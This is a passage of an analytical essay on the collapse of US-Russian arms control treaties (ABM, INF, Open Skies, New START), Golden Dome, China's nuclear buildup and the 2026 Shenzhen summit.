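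In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said that the Soviet Union and its hostility were gone, and that terrorists and rogue states were now the greatest threat to both the United States and Russia. He promised to cut deployed American strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and said that he and President Vladimir Putin agreed that the withdrawal would not undermine Russian security.

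The argument about missiles was stronger than the argument about terrorism. The attackers of 11 September 2001 used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. North Korea did build an ICBM, though it did not test one until 2017. The commission's warning was early but not baseless, and a government that waited for the first test would have had little time to build a defence.

These threats were not the only motive. A speaker at the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* recalled that the conservative think tank had worked on missile defence since the early 1980s, and that in 1995, three years before the North Korean launch, its study group had recommended overturning the treaty. As in Japan in the 1930s, a domestic movement had long wanted to escape the limits and finally got a government that agreed.

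Lavrov (2001) conveyed Putin's reply to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*. Putin accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal but called the decision mistaken. He argued that the treaty was one of the pillars of disarmament law and that its end must not leave a "legal vacuum" or weaken the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Russia had refused a joint withdrawal for that reason. But he said with "complete confidence" that the decision did not threaten Russia, which had long had an effective system for overcoming missile defences.

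In the White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), the press secretary promptly welcomed Putin's statement and agreed that Russia faced no threat. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *American Unilateralism*, however, warned that Russian and Chinese reactions might increase proliferation, the opposite of what Washington wanted.

Putin had said that Russia and the United States, unlike the other nuclear powers, could overcome missile defences. China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States. A hundred interceptors would make little difference to an attack by thousands of Russian warheads, but might stop most of a Chinese retaliation. China had the most to lose from the treaty's end, but it was not a party to the treaty and had no say.

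In terms of the earlier inequality, continued restraint was worth much less to the United States than in 1972, because Russia was unlikely to build a nationwide defence with or without the treaty. Leaving offered a possible defence against third states. Russia also seemed too weak to punish the United States for leaving, though its decline alone gave Washington no reason to leave. A state far ahead in AI could be tempted to leave an agreement for the same reasons.

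### START II and the Moscow Treaty

Russia had already linked START II to the ABM Treaty. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads and banned land-based ICBMs with multiple warheads. One incoming warhead can destroy as many as ten on such a missile, which makes it a tempting target and gives its owner reason to launch it early in a crisis. The Russian parliament did not approve START II until April 2000. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) reproduces part of the ratification law, which listed American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave START II.

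The United States withdrew anyway, and on 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. This was the clearest diplomatic damage from the withdrawal, but the loss was smaller than it sounds because START II had never entered into force. Russia had also made its entry into force conditional on Senate approval of the 1997 agreements, which the Senate had never voted on. Many Russian politicians disliked START II's ban on multiple warheads because it would have eliminated their country's most powerful missiles, and the American withdrawal gave them a respectable reason to keep those missiles.

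Meanwhile, the two countries had signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, because Putin wanted the promised reductions to be legally binding. Each side would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The treaty was about two pages long and had no verification system of its own. It did not require either side to destroy missiles or warheads, so each could store warheads and redeploy them later. Either side could also withdraw on three months' notice without citing an extraordinary event.

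Still, the arsenals continued to shrink, and in 2010 the two governments signed New START, which had inspections and detailed counting rules. Ten years after the withdrawal, an observer could reasonably have said that the warnings of a new arms race had been wrong.

### The weapons of 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament and said they were a response to the American withdrawal. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, lists three: an intercontinental hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. The glider can manoeuvre at relatively low altitude instead of following a predictable path through space. The cruise missile could in principle approach from any direction, and the torpedo avoids missile defences by travelling underwater.

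Carnegie finds Putin's explanation credible because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the treaty ended. But such a complicated weapon had probably been in development for more than two years, and Soviet engineers had worked on gliders in the 1980s, when they expected to face SDI. The treaty's end may therefore have saved an old project or increased its budget rather than started it. Russian planners had also known since at least the 1999 law that a national defence was coming, so they may have begun responding before the treaty ended.

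Putin also had reasons to exaggerate the link. Blaming Washington made expensive weapons look defensive, and he presented them less than three weeks before a presidential election. But all three weapons make the most sense as ways around a missile defence, because Russia's ordinary missiles could already reach the United States.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American institute that favours missile defence, argues that American defences have not started arms races and that restraint on defence has not led opponents to halt offensive build-ups. Its first example is the ABM Treaty. In the fifteen years after signing it, the Soviet Union increased its deployed strategic warheads several times over, even though the United States had almost no missile defences. But this shows only that limits on defence were not enough to stop an offensive build-up. The Soviet Union might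 have built even more if American defences had grown, and the institute's evidence can't rule that out.

China's behaviour is even harder to attribute to the withdrawal. Carnegie reports that Beijing worries about future American defences and has put multiple warheads on some of its ICBMs, a standard way to overwhelm interceptors. In 2021 China also tested an orbital weapon system. But its arsenal grew slowly for most of the two decades after the withdrawal and quickly only from about 2020, when China was richer and its relations with Washington had become much worse. Given its wealth and the threat from American conventional forces, China would probably have expanded its arsenal even under the ABM Treaty, though perhaps with fewer warheads per missile.

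### From 44 interceptors to Golden Dome

For many years the United States made modest use of its freedom from the treaty. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors against ICBMs, most in Alaska and the rest in California, which was fewer than half the number the treaty had permitted at a single site. The treaty would still have forbidden them because of where they were and what they defended. It would also have forbidden a 2020 test in which a ship-launched interceptor destroyed an ICBM target.

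In 2001 Bush told Russia that the new American defences were meant to work against terrorists and rogue states. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Bush may have been sincere, but his assurance could not bind a later president, and there was no longer a treaty that could.

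The first stage is much less ambitious than the order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that this stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Defending leaders so that they can order retaliation might strengthen deterrence, and the 1972 treaty had let each side protect its capital. The second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed-energy weapons. The US Space Force is separately running a competition for space-based interceptors, with flight tests due to begin in 2027.

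Estimates of the cost differ widely, and they describe different systems. The White House first estimated $175 billion, and Guetlein raised that to $185 billion in March 2026. In May, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would meet the president's order. CBO's David Mosher told senators in September that "we did not estimate the cost" of the Pentagon's own design, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*. The Pentagon had refused to brief his office on it.

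Most of CBO's total would pay for interceptors in space. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that 7,800 satellites would cost about $720 billion over 20 years. They have to orbit low enough to reach a missile within a few minutes of launch. The thin atmosphere at that height drags them down, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 of them every year.

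This fleet could engage up to ten ICBMs launched at the same time, according to ПРАЙМ's *В конгрессе оценили стоимость создания системы ПРО "Золотой купол"* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of Mosher's testimony. That is 780 satellites and $72 billion per missile, because at any moment most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth. A rival that prepared to launch twenty missiles together could force the United States to roughly double the fleet, and the ten extra missiles would cost far less than another 7,800 satellites. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) quotes CBO's conclusion that the system could not "fully counter a large attack" by Russia or China.

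Congress may not pay for much of this. It gave missile defence an extra $24 billion in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. For 2027, Trump asked for about $18 billion more through a separate budget bill that could pass with Republican votes alone, but the Senate's Republican leader indicated in September that this was unlikely. Two months later, a Republican-led committee cut the Golden Dome request in its draft bill and warned that relying on the separate bill "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

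Russian and Chinese planners can't safely wait for the result, since their own missiles take years to develop. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that in November 2026 the Congressional Research Service raised the questions of how they would respond and how arms control would be affected. The withdrawal did not make Golden Dome inevitable, and a later president could have left the treaty if Bush had not. But if the treaty were still in force, Trump would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal before testing an interceptor in space, and Russia could have used that time to bargain.

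## The end of the INF, Open Skies and New START treaties

The next three treaties to fail after the ABM Treaty were INF, Open Skies and New START. The United States accused Russia of violating all three, whereas it had left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of a violation. American officials also complained that China had never joined INF or New START and was building missiles quickly.

### The INF ban and its inspectors

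Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from owning, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft stayed legal. The ground-launched missiles alarmed European governments because some could reach their targets in about ten minutes, which would leave leaders almost no time to check whether a warning was real.

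By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but in return the United States gave up missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory. Soviet missiles of that class could not reach the continental United States.

A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because finding a single missile proves a violation, whereas under a ceiling of 500, inspectors who found one would still have to count the rest. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors confirmed the starting stocks, watched the destruction and made short-notice visits to declared sites. Each side could make 20 such visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end, for a total of 185. Each side also posted inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah,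 to check what came through the gates.

The ban had no end date, but inspections ended on 31 May 2001, and from then on each side depended on satellites and other intelligence. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun developing a forbidden missile by the mid-2000s. Continued inspections might well have missed it, because inspectors could visit only the sites on the treaty's lists and Russia could have built the missile elsewhere.

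### The 9M729

In July 2014, the Obama administration accused Russia of testing the cruise missile that Russia calls the 9M729, but did not name the missile or publish any evidence. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained the charge in more detail in November 2018.

The INF Treaty let a party test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test alone could have looked legal to an observer, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. Coats added that Russia had already deployed several battalions of the missile.

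Russia at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After American officials named the 9M729 in late 2017, Moscow admitted that the missile existed but denied that it broke the treaty. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed its launcher and launch container near Moscow and gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres. The United States stayed away. The display could not have settled much, because a missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, which nobody can judge from outside the launch container.

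Two things make the American charge credible despite the secrecy. First, all the NATO allies endorsed it in December 2018, including several that badly wanted to keep the treaty, although many of them probably relied on American intelligence. Second, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that images of debris from early 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine, which fits earlier reports of its use in 2022 and 2025. Ukrainian officials said one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

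If that distance is right, the Russian figure of 480 kilometres is very hard to believe. The firings took place after the treaty had ended, so Russia could in theory have extended the missile's range by then. But that would mean the United States had made up a claim about the missile's range that Russia later made true, which seems much less likely than the missile having exceeded the treaty's limit while the treaty was still in force.

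Russia's strongest countercharge concerned the American missile defence site at Deveselu in Romania, which uses a land version of the Mk 41, a launcher that ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Moscow said the treaty therefore banned the launcher. Washington answered that the site lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks and that nobody had ever tested one from it. Russia also objected to armed drones, which it called cruise missiles, and to the target rockets used in American missile defence tests.

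Russia's complaints about drones and target missiles were weak, because drones return after a flight and the INF Treaty exempted rockets used to test defences. Its complaint about the launchers in Romania was stronger. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a ground-based Mk 41 launcher in California. The Pentagon said that this launcher differed from the one in Romania, but the test showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable. Inspections at the Romanian site, Deveselu, might have resolved it. The two governments discussed exchanges of this kind but never agreed on one.

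### The American exit and the Russian moratorium

The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the INF Treaty on 2 August. Russia suspended its own participation and then promised not to deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and to allow mutual inspections, but still insisted that it complied with the treaty.

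The moratorium lasted, at least formally, until August 2025, when the Russian foreign ministry said the conditions for it had disappeared. The ministry pointed to the US Army's deployment of Typhon, a launcher that can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines in April 2024, and to American plans to station similar weapons in Germany.

Before this announcement, in November 2024, Russia had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI, write that it can carry several nuclear or conventional warheads and that Russia has deployed it to Belarus. Both sides now have weapons that they promised in 1987 never to own again, though far fewer than the 2,692 they destroyed.

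### Russia's violation or China's missiles?

When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he said that Russia was violating it and that China was free to build the missiles it banned. Which reason mattered more is disputed.

In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that about 95 percent of them would violate the INF Treaty if China were a party. These missiles could hit American bases in Japan and Guam, and the treaty barred the United States from deploying matching ones on land.

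The timing suggests that China was not the only motive for the American withdrawal from the INF treaty. China's missile force had been growing since the 1990s, and Washington had stayed in the treaty. General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking American military officer, told Congress in 2017 that the armed forces could meet all their requirements under the treaty, because ships and aircraft could carry missiles of the same range. After the treaty ended, the United States took almost five years to send a ground launcher to Asia. If it had left mainly to arm against China, it would presumably have had missiles closer to ready and some allies willing to host them.

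But the United States stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after first accusing Russia of violating it. By 2019 the violation was worse, since Russia had moved from testing to deployment, but the American position had changed too. The Obama administration wanted Russia to return to compliance. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had argued publicly for leaving the treaty since 2011, partly because of China. The United States later made its first overseas deployment of the Typhon missile launcher to the Philippines.

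Russia's violation of the treaty with the 9M729 missile gave the American president NATO's backing to leave. Without it, he would have found it very hard to withdraw over European objections. The violation also reduced the value to Washington of continued restraint, as did China's missiles, which the treaty had never limited and which made it less worth repairing.

Russian leaders also resented that the INF Treaty did not bind other states. China, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all had or were developing missiles that could reach Russia, and the treaty stopped Russia from matching them on land. In the mid-2000s, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov raised the possibility of leaving the treaty in talks with his American counterpart, at about the time development of the 9M729 missile apparently began. In 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but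 none with a serious missile force did. The growth of other states' missile forces may therefore help explain both the Russian evasion and the American exit. Moscow had reason to prefer evading the treaty to leaving it as long as the evasion worked, because the United States remained bound.

China had no reason to accept the 1987 terms. It would have had to scrap most of its missiles in exchange for nothing, since the United States had no ground-launched missiles in Asia to give up. The Soviet Union agreed to its lopsided cuts only after NATO had started deploying missiles that Moscow wanted removed.

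### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty allowed its parties to fly observation missions over one another's territory, but it limited no weapons. President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, and the Soviet Union refused. After the Cold War, members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact revived the idea and signed the treaty in 1992. It came into force in 2002. By 2020 it had 34 parties, which had flown more than 1,500 missions.

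Under the Open Skies Treaty, each party had to accept a yearly quota of flights based roughly on its size. A party that wanted to fly gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then submitted a flight plan. The route could cross any part of the host's territory, including military bases, and the host could object only on grounds of flight safety. The host's officers inspected the aircraft and flew on board. Its cameras could show objects about 30 centimetres across, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any other party could then buy a copy of the pictures.

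The Open Skies Treaty was valuable to small countries such as Estonia, which has no spy satellites. Under the treaty, Estonia could join a flight over western Russia, choose part of the route and show the photographs to anyone without exposing a secret source. Russian officers had been on the aircraft, so Moscow could not plausibly call the pictures fake. Open Skies was designed to produce evidence that governments could use in public, which the British complained in 1933 they could not do with their intelligence on German rearmament.

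The disputes over the Open Skies Treaty began with flights near Russia's borders. In 2014 Russia limited observation flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres per mission. It said that a long Polish flight had zigzagged over the area and disrupted civilian air traffic. The United States called the limit a violation, because the treaty sets maximum flight distances for whole countries and does not let a country set a shorter one for a single region.

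The Open Skies Treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border of a country that is not a party. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent countries and applied this rule along their borders. Accepting the restriction would have meant recognising the regions as countries, which Georgia and nearly every other country refused to do. Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights over its territory, and in 2018 the dispute prevented all treaty flights for a year.

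Russia also refused part of a flight over a large military exercise in September 2019. The United States had already responded to the earlier restrictions by limiting Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii. Russia's restrictions violated the treaty, or at least obstructed it, but most of Russia stayed open. American aircraft had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russian aircraft had over the United States. In early 2020 Russia let a joint American, Estonian and Latvian flight over Kaliningrad go slightly past the 500-kilometre limit.

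The United States had less to lose than its allies if the flights ended. Its satellites take sharper pictures, pass over Russia every day and need no permission. The Air Force's two Open Skies aircraft dated from the 1960s and kept breaking down, and replacing them would have cost about $250 million. American officials also complained that Russia was using its flights to photograph infrastructure it might attack in a war. Russia could presumably have gotten most of this information from satellites too, and the complaint would have applied almost equally to the American flights.

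Allied governments could buy commercial satellite images at a similar resolution, which weakens the case that they needed the Open Skies Treaty. But a company can sell its images to someone else first or stop selling them when its government asks. Satellites also can't fly beneath clouds, as aircraft can. Ten European countries said in May 2020 that they shared the American concerns about Russian compliance, regretted the American decision to withdraw and would continue the flights.

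The Trump administration gave notice that month and left the treaty on 22 November 2020. It ignored a law requiring it to warn Congress 120 days before giving any such notice, claiming that the law interfered with the president's powers.

Russia could then no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might share their images with Washington. Russia asked the remaining parties to promise in writing not to share images with the United States and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. They gave no new guarantees, replying that the treaty already covered these points. The Biden administration told Russia in May 2021 that it would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December.

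Russia invaded Ukraine ten weeks after it left the Open Skies Treaty. Commercial satellites had photographed its army gathering on the border for months, and newspapers had printed the pictures, so other countries could see the buildup without the treaty's flights. Russia's exit looks more like a symptom of bad relations than a cause of the war. No change in the balance of forces explains the American departure in 2020, but technology had changed by then, and the United States, the richest party, could see almost everything it wanted without the treaty.

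### New START loses its inspections

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed figures twice a year and told each other when they moved or converted a launcher. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could pick a missile at a base and count the objects on its nose, which were covered to hide their design. The host country did not know in advance which missile the inspector would choose, so even a few visits made it risky to hide extra warheads on any missile.

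The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, while inspections were still suspended. When the United States tried to resume visits in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions and flight bans imposed over the invasion of Ukraine kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms.

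On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" while asking to inspect its nuclear bases, and that it had helped Ukraine attack some of them. The next month, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported a Russian diplomat's statement that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Washington withheld its own data in return. Moscow later clarified that test notices would continue under an older agreement.

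The nuclear balance barely changed between New START's extension in 2021 and Russia's suspension of it in 2023, but the war in Ukraine changed what Russia wanted. Russia gained some leverage, or hoped to, by withdrawing cooperation that Washington valued. Putin promised to keep observing the treaty's numerical limits, which served Russia's own interests.

He seems to have more or less done so. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the State Department said in January 2025 that it could not certify Russian compliance for the previous year. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits but thought that it might have slightly exceeded 1,550 warheads at times. Without inspections, the United States could not prove a small violation even if it suspected one.

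### The last offer

New START could not be extended again, but Russia and the United States could still promise to respect its limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to them for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Trump administration reportedly considered the offer at first (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

It then let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026 without accepting. Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", and said American experts should work on a new, modernised treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed the charge that Washington was starting an arms race, saying Russia had stopped implementing the treaty three years earlier.

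When New START expired, it was unclear whether the two sides would keep to its limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Axios reported on 5 February that negotiators had talked overnight about continuing to observe them, though neither president had approved this. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. An American official, Christopher Yeaw, then publicly rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal". Russia nonetheless said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

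Moscow still says its offer is unanswered. On 20 October, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of any treaty "extremely dangerous" and urged that talks resume, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

The 1972 limits on missiles expired in 1977, their successor never took effect, and the next binding caps came only in 1994. The federation overlooks this gap when it calls the present the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. For much of the gap, both governments observed limits they had promised informally to keep. An informal promise in 2026 would have had a precedent, although in the earlier period each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite and cared less about the number of warheads on each missile.

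It is unclear how much the United States gave up by refusing. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges, and it did not cover Russia's roughly 1,800 shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START had never limited either. It also suited Russia, which was already near the limits and behind schedule with its new missiles. But the United States could probably not have exceeded the limits by much within a year, so accepting would have constrained it little and allowed time to negotiate.

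### The American argument about China

American officials most often gave China as the reason. When the United States signed New START in 2010, China had perhaps 250 warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 600 in its summary, with more in production. The Pentagon projects 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). To reach 1,000 from 620 in five years, China would have to add 76 warheads a year, nearly four times the estimated increase in 2025.

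China has added launchers faster than warheads. It has built about 320 silos in three new fields, and the Pentagon thinks more than 100 of them hold missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it does not have a missile for each one.

This matters because American planners aim many of their warheads at enemy missiles. They could not know which of the 320 new silos were empty, so they would have to target all of them. Assigning two warheads to each silo would take 640, or 41 percent of the warheads that New START let them deploy. The rest would still have to cover the targets in Russia.

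The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) concludes that the United States should be able to deliver roughly 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term, about 850 more than New START allowed. It also gives a fair account of critics' views. Some cite a 2013 Obama administration assessment that the force could shrink by up to a third, which would leave about 500 warheads to spare for China. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, thinks there is time to finish the current modernisation before deciding. Others believe the existing force is ample. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control with enormous reductions and warns about the effect of removing the limits.

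Which side is right depends mostly on what nuclear weapons are for. A few hundred surviving warheads would be enough to threaten unacceptable retaliation, and China's silos change that number little. But if the aim is to destroy as many enemy missiles as possible before launch, each new silo adds a target and so requires more warheads. The United States has long planned for this second aim, at least in part, so the number of warheads it wants depends on what a state outside the treaty builds, even one with an arsenal a sixth the size.

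A larger American force also creates a problem for any future limit. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on parity with the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. If Russia had 1,550 and China had 1,000, the United States would want 2,550. Russia would then want 2,550 as well, which would raise the American target to 3,550, and so on.

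No American government has asked for quite that much, and 2,400 is below the sum. But Kristensen and colleagues think Russia is modernising partly because it strongly wants parity with the United States, so it would probably respond to a large American increase. The two-party deal worked because equality was an obvious limit that both could accept, and there may be no such limit once a third arsenal matters.

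### Beijing's refusal

China has rejected three-way reduction talks since Trump first proposed them in his first term. It argues that its arsenal is much smaller and that the United States and Russia must make large cuts before asking it to accept limits.

The argument serves China's interests, but it isn't silly. The United States has a stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads, Russia 4,400 and China 620. A treaty that froze these stockpiles would hold China to 17 percent of the American level. Japan's navy found it humiliating to be held to 60 percent of American battleship tonnage under the Washington treaty. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would instead let China expand its deployed force about 45-fold, since it probably deploys no more than 34 in peacetime.

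Russia and the United States could make the three arsenals equal by cutting theirs to China's level, but each would have to scrap more than four-fifths of its stockpile, and neither has shown any interest in doing so.

Inspections would also be riskier for China than for the others. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where some are and still retaliate with the rest, but a smaller force depends more on hiding. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem, which should ease as China's arsenal grows. China may therefore be most willing to negotiate after it has caught up, and a rising state in the earlier bargaining models has the same reason to wait.

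The United States preferred not to discuss the arsenals of its allies Britain and France, which New START did not limit. Russian officials have repeatedly said that future talks must include those weapons. Britain raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021 and no longer publishes its actual numbers. An agreement that satisfied both American and Russian complaints about outside states would have to cover the arsenals of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

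### What each side has deployed

The best public figures on nuclear forces come from the same small group of researchers. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates American forces as of February 2026. A Russian news report on that study, Interfax's *Ядерный арсенал США на февраль 2026 года оценили в 3,7 тыс. боеголовок* (2026), gives the breakdown. The Russian figures are for March and the Chinese figures are for January.

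| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on strategic missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 | Up to 34 deployed in all |
| Warheads at bomber bases | 300 | 200 | |
| Shorter-range weapons deployed | 100 bombs in Europe | None known | |
| Warheads in storage | 1,930 | 2,604 | At least 586 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

These numbers are not directly comparable to New START's, because the treaty's rule for bombers ignored the bombs stored nearby. The American total would have been well within the treaty's limit. The Russian estimate for missiles alone is 46 warheads, or 3 percent, above the ceiling, but the researchers still judge that Russia appears to be within the limits. The gap is well within the error of their estimate, which they can no longer check against official data.

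The figures also date from within two months of the expiry, so they show where each side started but not what it has done since. Either side could add warheads without building any, by loading stored ones onto existing missiles. Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60 percent, to nearly 2,900 warheads. Loading would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines, and several years for land-based missiles.

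The United States has a similar option. To comply with New START, it disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen tubes but barred the Navy from spending the money until March 2026, after the treaty had ended. Filling all 56 tubes with missiles carrying the maximum of eight warheads each would add 448 warheads, although the missiles usually carry fewer. Pentagon officials have also outlined a push for shorter-range nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

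New missiles are arriving slowly. Russia's Sarmat, a heavy missile it meant to introduce in 2018, had its second known successful flight test in May 2026. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost estimate, so the missiles it is meant to replace may have to serve until 2050. For the next few years, slow production may limit both countries' arsenals as much as any treaty would.

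Both sides have already lost information. The old data exchanges let outside researchers use official totals to infer the number of warheads on each type of missile. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in their estimates to fall over time. They also warn that the public debate relies heavily on American military figures, which tend toward the worst case. Planners on each side have the same incentive to assume the worst, and now have less information to check their assumptions against.

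### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 in the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Trump had said beforehand that he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament, and he opened the meeting by saying the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reductions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

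The nuclear part of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published in full by Xinhua, is two sentences long. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits on any weapon and agreed on no inspections or exchange of data.

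The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the three leaders gave no timetable for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty. China's foreign minister said that working-level officials would stay in contact. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

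Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. This may be the most useful idea from the meeting. A crisis line doesn't require China to reveal or limit its forces, so Beijing can accept it without giving up its position. China has still not changed its stance on reductions, and Xi's call for a world free of nuclear weapons included no specific commitment.

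Reagan and Gorbachev put the sentence about nuclear war in a joint statement in Geneva in November 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to pave the way for the INF Treaty two years later. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France also issued the sentence jointly in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. In 1985 American and Soviet negotiators were already bargaining over specific missiles, and both sides had some to trade. In November 2026 the United States, China and Russia had not announced a date for a first meeting.

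## Whether shifts in power explain the collapses

Power is always shifting somewhere, so anyone who looks for a shift before a treaty ended will find one. China was building missile silos before New START expired, and the Soviet Union had dissolved before the United States left the ABM Treaty. Neither fact shows that the treaty would have lasted without the shift.

### A claim that can fail

A shift in power can explain an exit only if it had already happened, or the government already expected it, when the government decided to leave. The shift must also have changed what the government stood to gain by leaving or lose by staying. And it should appear in the government's reasoning, preferably as recorded in private papers, because officials choose their public reasons partly for effect.

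These tests are easy to rig because different kinds of power can move in different directions, and an analyst can always pick the one that fits. It is safer to count only changes that affect the value of what the treaty limits. Growth in Japan's army, for example, would not count as a reason to leave a treaty on battleships.

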